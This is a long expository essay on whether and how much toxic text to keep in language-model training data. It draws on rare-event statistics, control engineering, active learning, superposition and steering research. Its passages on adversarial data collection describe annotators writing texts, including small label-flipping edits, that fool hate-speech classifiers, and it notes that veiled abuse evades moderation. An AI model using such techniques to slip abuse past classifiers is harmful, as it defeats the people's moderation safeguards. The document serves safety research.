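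In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of rebalancing data without collecting more. They fitted models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using the records of 2,695 women, and tested them on 674 others. They raised the share of malignant tumours in the training records from 19.2 per cent to half by discarding benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or generating artificial malignant cases that lay between real ones. None of these methods made the models better at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones, and all of them inflated the predicted risks, by between 1.32 and 1.50 on the log-odds scale. King and Zeng's formula gives an expected inflation of ln(0.808/0.192) = 1.44.

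At the usual cutoff of 50 per cent, the original model detected only about 30 per cent of the cancers. Rebalancing the data or lowering the original model's cutoff to 19.2 per cent raised this to between 69 and 75 per cent. Adjusting the cutoff after training therefore achieved as much as changing the data, and it left the probabilities accurate.

More flexible models may behave differently. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a study in which resampling seemed to improve discrimination for some machine-learning algorithms, but the resulting models often predicted too many events.

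Logistic regression underestimates the probability of an event when the data contain very few cases of it, which King and Zeng give as another reason to want more cases. In a simple version of the model, the intercept is too low by roughly 1 divided by twice the number of cases. The estimated odds are therefore about 5 per cent too low with ten cases and about 0.05 per cent too low with a thousand. Even a heavily filtered web corpus probably contains many thousands of toxic texts, so this bias is no reason to add more.

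### When the slopes change as well

All of this assumes the logistic model is correct. Xie and Manski (1989), in *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples*, argue that researchers should not treat a case-control sample like a random one unless they are confident in the model. If the true relation has a different shape, the sampling also changes the estimated slopes, and correcting the intercept does not fix them.

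Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. A tenth of the population has a family history of it, and half the population eats oatmeal. The true log-odds of disease are:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 | −4 |
| Oatmeal | −10 | −1 |

In a hypothetical example, oatmeal protects most people but endangers those with a family history of the disease. A researcher fits a model that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. The estimated coefficient is 1.4 with data from the whole population, which makes oatmeal look dangerous, but −0.83 with equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes it look protective.

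The reversal happens because logistic regression fits probabilities, and a change in log-odds alters a probability most when it is near one half. In the whole population, people without a family history have a risk below 1 per cent whether or not they eat oatmeal, so they have little influence on the fit. Balancing the sample adds about 3.8 to every log-odds value in the table. Oatmeal now lowers the probability of disease for people without a family history from about 23 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and because they are the large majority, they determine the sign of oatmeal's estimated effect.

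Smaller errors in the model have milder effects. Scott (2006), in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, describes calculations in which the researcher fits a straight line to log-odds that truly follow a slight curve. A standard test on 200 cases and 200 controls would detect the curve only about half the time. One person in 400 has the disease. When the relation curves upwards, the fitted slope is 3.25 for the whole population and 2.77 for a balanced sample. When it curves downwards, the slopes are 1.89 and 2.61. Each is the true slope at some point on the curve, but the population figure describes people at higher risk and the balanced figure describes people closer to the average. Which one is better depends on whose risk the researcher wants to predict.

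Language models are much more flexible than a straight line, so this problem may affect them less. But a model with limited room for concepts still has to compromise, and the mixture of training text affects how. The amount of harmful text could then change what a model treats as abuse as well as how often it is abusive. If the simple bargain held exactly, models trained on different amounts of harmful text would differ in their default behaviour by a correctable shift, and the rest of what they had learned about abuse would differ only in precision. The oatmeal example is a reason to test whether this is true.

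### Weighting the sample back

Importance weighting is another way to correct the distortion. Each observation counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the weights are

τ/ȳ for a case and (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) for a control

If cases make up 1 per cent of the population and half of the sample, each case has weight 0.02 and each control has weight 1.98. As the sample grows, the weighted fit converges on the fit that the whole population would produce, even when the model is wrong. Xie and Manski therefore prefer weighting when the logistic form is in doubt.

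The drawback of weighting is higher variance. The researcher makes an effort to collect cases, then counts each one about a hundredth as much as a control. According to Scott, survey statisticians sometimes try to keep the largest weight within ten times the smallest, whereas ratios in case-control studies can reach several hundred or more. In a study of meningitis in Auckland, weighting was about 50 per cent efficient, so it needed about twice as many observations as the unweighted method for the same precision. In a study of brain cancer, it was less than 20 per cent efficient.

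Limiting the weights is a compromise between full weighting and no weighting. In Scott's example with the downward curve, full weighting was 16 per cent efficient. Limiting the ratio of the weights to 10:1 raised that to 70 per cent, and the fitted slope then described people about halfway between the two groups. Full weighting was so imprecise in this example that, with 200 cases and 200 controls, its average squared error was larger than the unweighted method's even when the target was the population slope. Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, conclude that the usual belief that weighting is more robust is "not always justified".

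Fithian and Hastie compared the methods on simulated data in which 1 per cent of observations were cases and the fitted model was wrong. Their own method, local case-control sampling, did best.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample, unweighted | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Balanced sample, weighted | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Local case-control sampling | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 |

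Local case-control sampling starts with a rough preliminary model and keeps mainly the observations it gets wrong. If the preliminary model gives a text a probability p of being toxic, the developer keeps the text with probability 1 − p if it is toxic and with probability p if it is harmless. A crude insult with p = 0.95 has a 5 per cent chance of staying in the sample, while a polite but contemptuous remark with p = 0.05 has a 95 per cent chance. Among harmless texts, friendly swearing with p = 0.9 usually stays, and a recipe with p = 0.001 almost never does. The developer then fits a new model to this sample and adds the preliminary model's coefficients to the new ones to correct for the uneven sampling.

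When the logistic model is correct and the preliminary estimate is good, the final estimates have exactly twice the variance of estimates from the full data. In another of Fithian and Hastie's simulations, the method achieved this with only about one observation in 200. Applied to toxic text, it would favour toxic examples that look harmless and harmless examples that look toxic, and would need little of the blatant abuse that makes up much of an unfiltered forum.

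A developer could also use importance weights in pretraining, by multiplying the prediction error on each harmful document by a small number. Suppose 1 per cent of the continuations of some prompt are naturally abusive, and the developer raises this to 10 per cent. With weights of 0.1 for the abusive continuations and 1.1 for the others, the weighted error is smallest when the model gives abuse a probability of 1 per cent, the same as without the extra text. Whether the model would still represent abuse more clearly depends on whether the number of examples matters or their share of the total training signal, which is an open question. The model would have trained on about ten times as many abusive examples, but their share would be unchanged.

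### Disturbing a system in order to control it

Control engineers face a similar trade-off when they build a model of a machine or process that is already running. They often have to disturb it to learn how it responds, and the disturbance makes it run worse in the meantime.

Consider a heated room. Let yₜ be the difference between its temperature and the target at time t, and let uₜ be the adjustment to the heater. Suppose that

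yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + b uₜ + eₜ

where eₜ is random noise, from draughts for example. A simple thermostat sets uₜ = −k yₜ. Substituting this into the equation gives

yₜ₊₁ = (a − bk) yₜ + eₜ

However long the engineer watches, they can learn only the combination a − bk from the data. If k = 1, a room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 behaves just like one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Designing a better thermostat requires knowing a and b separately, but the engineer can't separate them because the current thermostat always reacts in the same way.

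The engineer can solve the problem by adding small, varied changes to the heater setting. The technical requirement is persistent excitation. Let φₜ be the list of quantities that multiply the unknowns, here (yₜ, uₜ). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a number α > 0 and a window length such that, in every window of that length,

Σ φₜφₜᵀ − αI has no negative eigenvalue

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, the information matrix must never become singular as new data replace old. With the simple thermostat uₜ is always a fixed multiple of yₜ, so the matrix is singular and the condition fails.

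Random disturbances do not always produce data that cover enough of a system's behaviour. Blanke and Lelarge (2023), in *FLEX*, study systems such as a pendulum with friction, whose behaviour changes with the size of the swing. Random pushes tend to cancel out while friction brings the pendulum back to rest, so the data cover only small swings. Their algorithm instead chooses each push to add as much information as possible, given what it has learned so far. They also test whether the resulting model is useful for control, which is the purpose of the exploration.

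Blanke and Lelarge explore first and control afterwards. In dual control, a term the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced around 1960, a controller does both at once. Each action affects the system now and also produces information that improves later actions. The best action may therefore have a slightly worse immediate effect than the safest one. Calculating the best action exactly is usually impractical, because the calculation has to cover everything the controller might learn from every possible sequence of actions.

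The analogy with language models is strongest for testing. A developer who sees only polite conversations with a chatbot is like the engineer watching the thermostat, and has to provoke the model to find out how it reacts. But hostile prompts are enough for that, and the developer can use them after training, like the prompts used to find steering directions.

A result about how much disturbance to apply is more useful for choosing training data. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, consider a factory process with an unsatisfactory controller. To design a new one, engineers must first measure the process, and any disturbance they add spoils some of the product. Earlier methods fixed the size of the disturbance and made the resulting model as accurate as possible. Bombois and colleagues instead fix the performance the new controller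 must achieve and look for the least disruptive experiment that makes it possible.

They begin with the set of all processes that remain plausible after the experiment. The new controller must perform adequately on every one of them, which limits how large the set can be and so determines how much information the engineers need. The information from N measurements has the form

N × (information from the added disturbance + information from ordinary noise)

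where both terms in the brackets are for a single measurement. A longer experiment therefore needs a smaller disturbance. It may need none at all, provided that the existing controller is complex enough. In the heated room, a thermostat that also reacted to the previous temperature reading would make a and b identifiable from the draughts alone.

In the paper's simulated example, 4,901 measurements from normal operation were enough to design a satisfactory controller, with no added disturbance. Allowing for errors in the engineers' initial estimates raised the number needed to 5,897. Experiments with 500 to 4,500 measurements needed an added disturbance. A carefully designed disturbance disrupted operation between a third and a half as much as random noise that gave the same result.

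By this reasoning, the right amount of harmful text is the least that allows the required control, which may be far less than the amount that gives the most information. Suppose, for illustration, that control of toxicity depends on the number of toxic documents and that a million varied ones are enough. In a corpus of a billion documents that is 0.1 per cent, whereas the design that gives the most information about a straight-line relationship would make half the corpus toxic. If the corpus had the 0.2 per cent toxic share that Meta's classifier found in the Llama 2 data, it would already contain enough, and the developer could keep the natural text and add none. In a corpus of 100 million documents, the same share would supply only a fifth of what was needed.

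Bombois and colleagues assume that the true process belongs to the family of models the engineers are fitting, which nobody can assume for a language model. Harmful text also has a lasting effect on a language model, whereas the disturbance in a factory ends with the experiment. This is another reason to prefer the smallest sufficient amount of harmful text.

To find that amount, a developer must first define adequate control, for example as a maximum rate of toxic replies together with a maximum loss of general ability. When researchers don't know in advance how much data they need, King and Zeng suggest starting with all the cases and an equal number of controls, then collecting more controls only if the estimates aren't precise enough for the purpose. A developer could similarly start with the harmful text already in web data and add more only if the resulting model doesn't meet the developer's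 definition of adequate control.

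## Evidence from active learning

A developer who collects harmful text in stages, as King and Zeng suggest for rare events, can use the model's errors to choose what to collect next, a method called active learning. The developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses it to pick more examples for people to label, retrains it and repeats. The aim is to save on labelling, since a website's operator may have millions of comments but money to label only a few thousand. Developers of moderation classifiers have used active learning for years, so there are direct experiments on whether seeking out bad examples helps a model.

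### Ways to choose examples

In uncertainty sampling, the developer runs the current classifier on the unlabelled texts and sends annotators those with a predicted probability closest to one half. This roughly approximates the best design for a logistic model, which also favours borderline texts. The developer re-estimates the slope in each round.

Uncertainty sampling can select hundreds of near-copies of one confusing text. Diversity methods avoid this by choosing examples that differ from those already labelled. Core-set selection chooses examples to keep every unlabelled text close to a labelled one in the model's activation space. Log-determinant selection applies D-optimality, adding whichever example most increases the determinant of the information matrix.

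In adversarial collection, annotators write texts that they expect the current model to misclassify and immediately see whether it does. The developer then retrains the model on these texts, and the annotators try to fool the new version.

### Finding rare cases

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Only 0.04 per cent of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labelling prompts at random would find one example in about 2,500. The team instead scored a large random sample with the current classifier. Annotators then labelled some texts picked at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5.

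To test this procedure, the team trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples, then added about 2,000 newly labelled texts to each one's training data in each of three rounds. The procedure chose the texts for one classifier, and the other's were chosen at random. About 40 per cent of the actively chosen texts were harmful in some way, against 3.4 per cent of the random ones. Active selection improved the classifier more in every category, and by up to ten times in rare ones. But this comparison can't separate the benefit of a larger number of harmful texts from the benefit of better-chosen ones.

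An experiment on a harmless task comes closer to separating them. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) trained models to find pairs of Quora questions that ask the same thing. Only about one pair in 200,000 in their test data matched. They also trained models to match questions with Wikipedia sentences that answer them. They measured average precision, the share of flagged pairs that really match, averaged over different cutoffs. The table compares ways of choosing the training pairs for one model design.

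| Training pairs | Quora, average precision | Wikipedia, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Original dataset, with every known match | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Every known match, random non-matches | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| Pairs the model rated most likely to match | 32.4% | 15.1% |
| Pairs the model was least certain about | 32.5% | 20.1% |

Uncertainty sampling found only 87,594 of the 124,625 matching Quora pairs available for training, yet it beat both datasets that had all of them, so the non-matches must have made the difference. Choosing the pairs most likely to match found more matches (103,181) but did not improve the result. In moderation, the equivalent of a useful non-match would be a harmless text that resembles abuse, such as a victim quoting a slur. A developer who wants a model to recognise abuse may therefore need more of these harmless texts as well as more abuse.

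The chosen pairs partly suited the model that had chosen them. A model with a different design reached only 8.9 per cent when trained on the same Quora pairs, compared with 16.4 per cent when trained on random pairs with the same numbers of matches and non-matches.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known adversarial experiment on hate speech. Twenty trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds, 54 per cent of them hateful. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits of existing ones that reversed the label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council" so that the model could not rely on the surrounding words.

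The first model had trained on almost 469,000 entries from existing datasets, and 54.7 per cent of the annotators' entries fooled it. The fourth model had also trained on three rounds of adversarial entries, and only 27.7 per cent fooled it, although the annotators had become more skilled. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test of particular weaknesses, rose from 60 to 95 per cent. That rise may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because in the second round the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck. Still, a modest number of targeted examples produced improvements that hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones had not.

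### When hard examples do harm

The second of those four models labelled too many harmless texts as hateful. It had trained on the first round of adversarial entries, 65 per cent of which were hateful, with each entry counted five times. On HateCheck it correctly classified 91 per cent of hateful texts but only 67 per cent of harmless ones, a lower score on harmless texts than the first model's. The fourth model correctly classified 95 per cent of hateful texts and 93 per cent of harmless ones. The later rounds were half harmless and included the edited pairs, which may explain the improvement.

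Markov and colleagues found similar errors on a smaller scale. Their classifier marked the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were harmful. It also gave high hate scores to texts with a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. King and Zeng describe this problem, which arises when cases and controls come from different sources.

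To fix this, the team added 69,000 artificial examples that put the same insulting words next to a group of people in one sentence and an object in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score for hate rose from 0.42 to 0.55, but its score for graphic violence fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real users then raised the scores to 0.84 for hate and 0.44 for graphic violence.

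Some examples are hard because the model cannot learn them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four sets of questions about photographs, and the methods generally did no better than random choice. The models could not learn between 25 and 30 per cent of the available questions, such as those that required reading a word on a wall. The models stayed uncertain about these questions, so the methods kept choosing them. After the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice.

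Current models can read words in photographs, so the same questions might now be useful. Whether an example is too hard depends on the learner. A small trial model might gain nothing from coded insults that a larger model could learn from.

Training on adversarial examples can also improve a model's performance on other adversarial examples while worsening it on ordinary ones. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others just wrote questions. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of each type of question. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for RoBERTa, a different model from the one the workers had tried to fool.

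| Training questions | Ordinary test questions | Test questions that had fooled a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 42.9% |
| Written to fool a model, whether or not they did | 72.5% | 48.0% |
| Only those that did fool it | 67.9% | 49.2% |

Training on attempts to fool the model raised scores by about 5 points on the hard test and lowered them by 2 on the ordinary one. Keeping only the successful attempts gained 1 more point on the hard test but lost almost 5 on the ordinary one. On 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary questions. Vidgen and colleagues tested their models on adversarial entries and HateCheck, so their results don't rule out a similar loss on everyday posts.

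Active selection also makes the training data unrepresentative. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derived weights to correct this. Like importance weights, they count an example more if it had a low chance of selection. The weights improved linear regression, but small neural networks that classified images did no better with them, and often slightly worse. This is because a network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples, while active selection picks unusually hard examples, which push the training error up. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. This cancellation probably helps less in pretraining, because a model that sees most of its text only once or a few times has less chance to overfit.

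### Selecting data for language models

*FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) applies optimal design to language models, using it to choose sentences for supervised fine-tuning. It represents each token by the activations x from which the model's last layer predicts that token. The algorithm starts with V as the identity matrix. At each step, it selects the sentence that would most increase log det V, then adds xxᵀ to V for each token in that sentence.

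For a text with a single vector x, the determinant grows by the factor

det(V + xxᵀ) / det V = 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x

Suppose the first coordinate of x measures open hostility and the second measures sarcasm. There are three candidates: a crude insult A = (2, 0), a similar insult B = (1.8, 0.4) and a mildly sarcastic remark C = (0, 1). At the first step V⁻¹ is the identity, so the factors are 1 plus the squared lengths, which gives 5 for A, 4.4 for B and 2 for C. The algorithm picks A, and V becomes

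V = [5 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The factor for B is now 1 + 1.8²/5 + 0.4² = 1.81, while the factor for C is still 2. The algorithm therefore picks C, although B is nearly twice as long, because A has already supplied most of what B could add.

The first choice was still the most extreme text. In logistic regression, the factor μ(1 − μ) would reduce the value of a text with an obvious label. To avoid depending on unknown parameters, FisherSFT replaces the corresponding factor with a constant, so it has no built-in preference for borderline cases. It can also choose outliers. For example, a garbled text at (0, 3) would easily have been chosen over C, with a factor of 10.

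In a test on simulated data, FisherSFT needed 1,000 sentences to match the lowest worst-case error that any rival method reached with 2,000. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on selections from 10,000 sentences of Shakespeare. GPT-4o, a larger model, compared the texts that resulted and preferred FisherSFT's to those from random selection in 56 to 80 per cent of cases. FisherSFT's narrowest win over any rival was 52 per cent, which means little with 100 prompts.

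Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, represent each example by its gradient g, which describes how training on the example would change the model's weights. The information matrix uses ggᵀ, which is the same for g and −g. An example that makes a model ruder and one that makes it more polite can therefore carry exactly the same information. SPICE takes account of the direction by adding a penalty:

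score = information gain − λ × max(0, −cosine of g with ḡ)

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the examples chosen so far, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the vectors for A and C are gradients, ḡ = (1, 0.5). Adding another example at (2, 0) or one at (−2, 0) would increase the log-determinant by the same amount, ln 1.8 = 0.59. But the example at (−2, 0) has a cosine of −0.89 with ḡ, so with λ = 0.1 its score drops to 0.50. It can still be chosen if no other candidate scores higher.

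The researchers chose 10 per cent of 97,500 training examples in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen2 scored 58.0 with SPICE's selection, 56.4 with all the data and 55.5 with a random 10 per cent. For LLaMA2, the scores were 31.1, 30.8 and 30.1. Performance was worse without the penalty.

The results behind these averages varied by benchmark. More than a third of Qwen2's gain over training on the full data came from one instruction-following benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, LLaMA2 scored 43.5 when trained on all the data and 40.3 when trained on the 10 per cent selected by SPICE. The other 10 per cent selections all lowered the score by a similar amount. Training on a subset can therefore preserve average ability while weakening a particular behaviour.

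SPICE's score has the same form as a trade-off between information and harm, but its penalty measures how much an example disagrees with the others, so it might penalise abusive examples in a mostly polite dataset and polite examples in a mostly abusive one.

Optimal design can also choose which answers people compare when they provide feedback for reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select both the pairs of answers and the annotators. Let z be the difference between the features of the two answers, θ the weights that turn features into a quality score, and β the annotator's reliability on that type of question. The probability μ that the annotator prefers the second answer follows

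log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β θᵀz

One comparison then contributes β²μ(1 − μ)zzᵀ to the information matrix. In the most useful pairs, the answers differ in their features but are close enough in quality that the annotator's choice is hard to predict. Comparing a helpful answer with an abusive one would reveal little, because nearly everyone would choose the helpful one. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, their method minimises the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix. Earlier designs for preference data used a linear approximation and lacked this guarantee. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and the annotators' reliability is known, although developers can estimate reliability from past answers.

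### Recognising abuse and producing it

Models can often learn more from veiled abuse than from blatant abuse. In the hate speech experiment, threats fooled the models 18.2 per cent of the time and dehumanising language 24.8 per cent. Subtle animosity fooled them 46.4 per cent of the time, and support for hateful groups or events 55.4 per cent, though that last category had only 207 entries. The models already recognised most of the blatant material. If this also holds for generative models, an archive of crude abuse is a poor choice of training data. However, a model that learned to write veiled abuse would produce text that moderation classifiers often miss.

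A language model pretrained on a dataset that is 54 per cent hateful would learn to write hateful entries, whereas a classifier trained on the same data only outputs labels. A developer can therefore use the harmful examples to train a separate classifier and leave them out of the language model's corpus. Preference data offer similar protection because the annotator marks the abusive answer as worse and the reward model learns to give it a low score. Ordinary pretraining text has no such label, although the context may supply one, as when a moderator's warning follows an insult.

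Another difference is that active learning saves human labelling, which pretraining doesn't need. A developer with a web corpus already has plenty of abusive text, and the main drawback of keeping it is its effect on the model's behaviour.

All the language classifiers described here also started from pretrained models. OpenAI's moderation classifier began as a GPT model, and the hate speech classifiers began as RoBERTa. The researchers changed only the examples used after pretraining. Perhaps a few thousand labels were enough because the pretraining data already contained a great deal of abuse, or perhaps a general knowledge of language would have been enough. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing models pretrained on data with different amounts of abuse.

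## Evidence from inside models: does exposure make a behaviour easier to locate?

A classifier built on a pretrained model uses that model's activations, so it needs fewer labelled examples if the activations already separate abuse from other text. The case for keeping harmful text in training data relies on the claim that exposure improves this separation by giving abuse its own direction in the activations.

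### Why directions overlap

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a network that represents three features in two dimensions must let some features overlap. The most even arrangement places the three lines 60 degrees apart, which gives every pair an absolute cosine of 0.5.

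The network could also favour one feature by placing its line 80 degrees from both of the others. That feature's entanglement E(i), its largest absolute cosine with any other feature, would fall to 0.17. But the other two features' lines would be only 20 degrees apart, so their entanglement would rise to 0.94.

For N features in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the Welch bound limits how well any arrangement can do:

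largest E(i) ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The proof uses the N × N matrix of dot products between the unit vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most M of them are above zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least N²/M, and it equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Removing the diagonal leaves N(N − 1) squared cosines that sum to at least N²/M − N. Their average, and therefore the largest of them, is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). For three features in a plane, this gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the largest absolute cosine, which the even arrangement achieves.

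As the number of features grows, the bound approaches 1/√M. Li and colleagues report a hidden size of 1,024 for their Olmo-1B models, so the limit is about 0.03. Even among a million random directions in a space that large, the closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Lack of room alone therefore can't explain a large overlap between, say, toxicity and informal speech. More plausibly, the two occur together in the training text, or separating them would have reduced the prediction error too little for the network to learn to do so.

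### A small network with one rare pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether the amount of data affects how a network arranges its features. They generated training sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which step through the same four symbols in different orders. For example, one chain might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each chain can start at any of the four symbols, which gives 12 distinct sequences, and they counted each sequence as a feature.

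The model was a four-layer transformer, the standard design for language models. Its residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, had only four dimensions. For N = 12 and M = 4, the Welch bound is √(8/44), or 0.43.

The researchers under-sampled one chain to varying degrees and trained ten networks with different random seeds on each mixture. When the chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the other features. As the amount of data from that chain increased, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

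The experiment therefore shows a benefit from making an under-represented pattern as common as the others, but gives no reason to expect a further benefit from making it more common than that. It is also unclear what "equally common" would mean for a web corpus, where most concepts are rare. Abuse is probably much more common than beekeeping, even at the 0.2 per cent that Meta's classifier found in Llama 2's data. A heavily filtered corpus is closer to the toy network's training data, so the result is better evidence for lighter filtering than for adding abuse.

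The other features' entanglement of 0.8 is nearly twice the bound, so training did not get close to the arrangement with the least overlap. The data could therefore still affect the overlap even when a network has dimensions to spare. But the 12 sequences had no meanings to connect them, whereas abuse is related to anger and slang in ways that more data would not remove. The chain's share of the data also rose with its number of examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

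### How often a fact must appear

Evidence from full-sized models favours the number. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the model's activations for the subject at a middle layer, and o the final activations from which it predicts the object. The researchers asked whether a single linear rule

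o ≈ Ws + b

works for a whole relation, such as musicians and their instruments. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then used the rule to edit a subject's activations so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They call the success rate of these edits causality. It is a fairly direct measure of control, because it shows whether a simple change to the activations has the intended effect.

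Across 24 relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. Average causality exceeded 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The threshold appears to be lower in larger models, but this is tentative because the comparison covers only three.

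Merullo and colleagues examined versions of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They found that the threshold number of co-occurrences did not depend on the stage, even though a thousand co-occurrences are a nearly 50 times larger share of 41 billion tokens than of 2 trillion. Common relations passed the threshold early and rarer ones late, but both had good linear rules once they passed it. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a large corpus needs only a tiny share of toxic text, although a particular slur or a new form of coded abuse might still be too rare.

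Toxicity may behave differently, because it is a property of a whole passage and gives the model no single object to retrieve. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work. They also observed existing models without changing the data, so common facts might have good linear rules partly for reasons other than their frequency. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites later work in which co-occurrence predicted, but did not fully explain, whether a model learned a fact.

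Some rare facts had no good linear rule even though the model could recall them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time when its prompt included examples, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. These stars and constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Hazardous knowledge that slips through a filter might likewise be available to a user with a good prompt but difficult for a developer to steer. That would support thorough filtering as much as no filtering. The problem may also be uncommon, since the rate of correct answers was far above the rate of successful edits for only two of the 24 relations.

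### What predicts successful steering

Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others in the same model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) investigated why in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety, each with desired and undesired answers. For each set, they computed a steering vector μ, the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. They measured how quickly each of six chat models came to prefer the desired answers as they strengthened the steering.

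The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of desired group + total variance of undesired group)

The total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. If the two groups' averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4²/(8 + 8) = 1. Doubling the distance would raise it to 4. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Consistency, meaning how closely each pair's activation difference pointed along μ, predicted steerability almost as well.

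Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, had found much the same with 36 sets of questions and one Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences agreed in direction and the two groups separated well along the steering line. Harmful text could therefore make a model easier to steer by moving toxic and harmless examples further apart. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can, since their probes detected toxicity somewhat more accurately in Olmo-1B after the model was trained on 4chan. But Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, compared behaviours in finished models, so neither study shows what more training text would do.

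Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well μ matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but was unrelated to the largest overlap between any two features (correlation −0.01). This counts against the claim that less entanglement makes steering work better. Less entanglement could still reduce side effects, because the researchers measured only the intended change, not the models' fluency or their performance on other tasks.

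A simplified model shows why side effects matter so much when comparing an exposed model with a filtered one. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a network that has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. In their set-up, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token by

e^(αM)

and then rescales the results to sum to one. M is the token's average log-probability in the toxic contexts used to build the steering vector, minus its average log-probability in the harmless ones.

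Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.1 per cent in harmless contexts. In hostile contexts, a model exposed to abuse gives it 10 per cent and a filtered model gives it 1 per cent. Steering away from toxicity (with a negative α) then has these effects in a hostile context:

| Strength of steering | Insult, exposed model | Insult, filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
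| 2 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

Without steering, the exposed model is ten times as likely as the filtered one to produce the insult, but at strength 2 it is only a tenth as likely, because the sharper contrast in its training data gives it a longer steering vector. This doesn't show that the exposed model is easier to control, since a fair comparison has to hold the loss of general ability equal. To bring the probability of the insult down to 0.001 per cent, steering has to shift its log-odds by about 9.3 in the exposed model and only 6.9 in the filtered one, where the insult was less likely to begin with.

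That loss eventually becomes severe as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens become more likely up to some strength and then less likely, until the output collapses onto a few tokens. They found a similar pattern in tests on 11 language models. Steering is therefore useful only within a limited range of strengths. Exposure would help if it allowed a larger reduction in toxicity within that range. We can't tell from the simplified model whether it does, because the model assumes perfect learning whatever the data.

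### Steering with a model's own training data

Some developers publish their post-training data, so researchers can use it to test one version of the exposure argument. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) asked in *Genesis Steering* whether examples from a model's own safety training make better steering vectors than outside examples. They studied refusal in Tülu-3-8B, an open model, and scored each vector from 0 to 1 by how often it could change the model's response in the intended direction.

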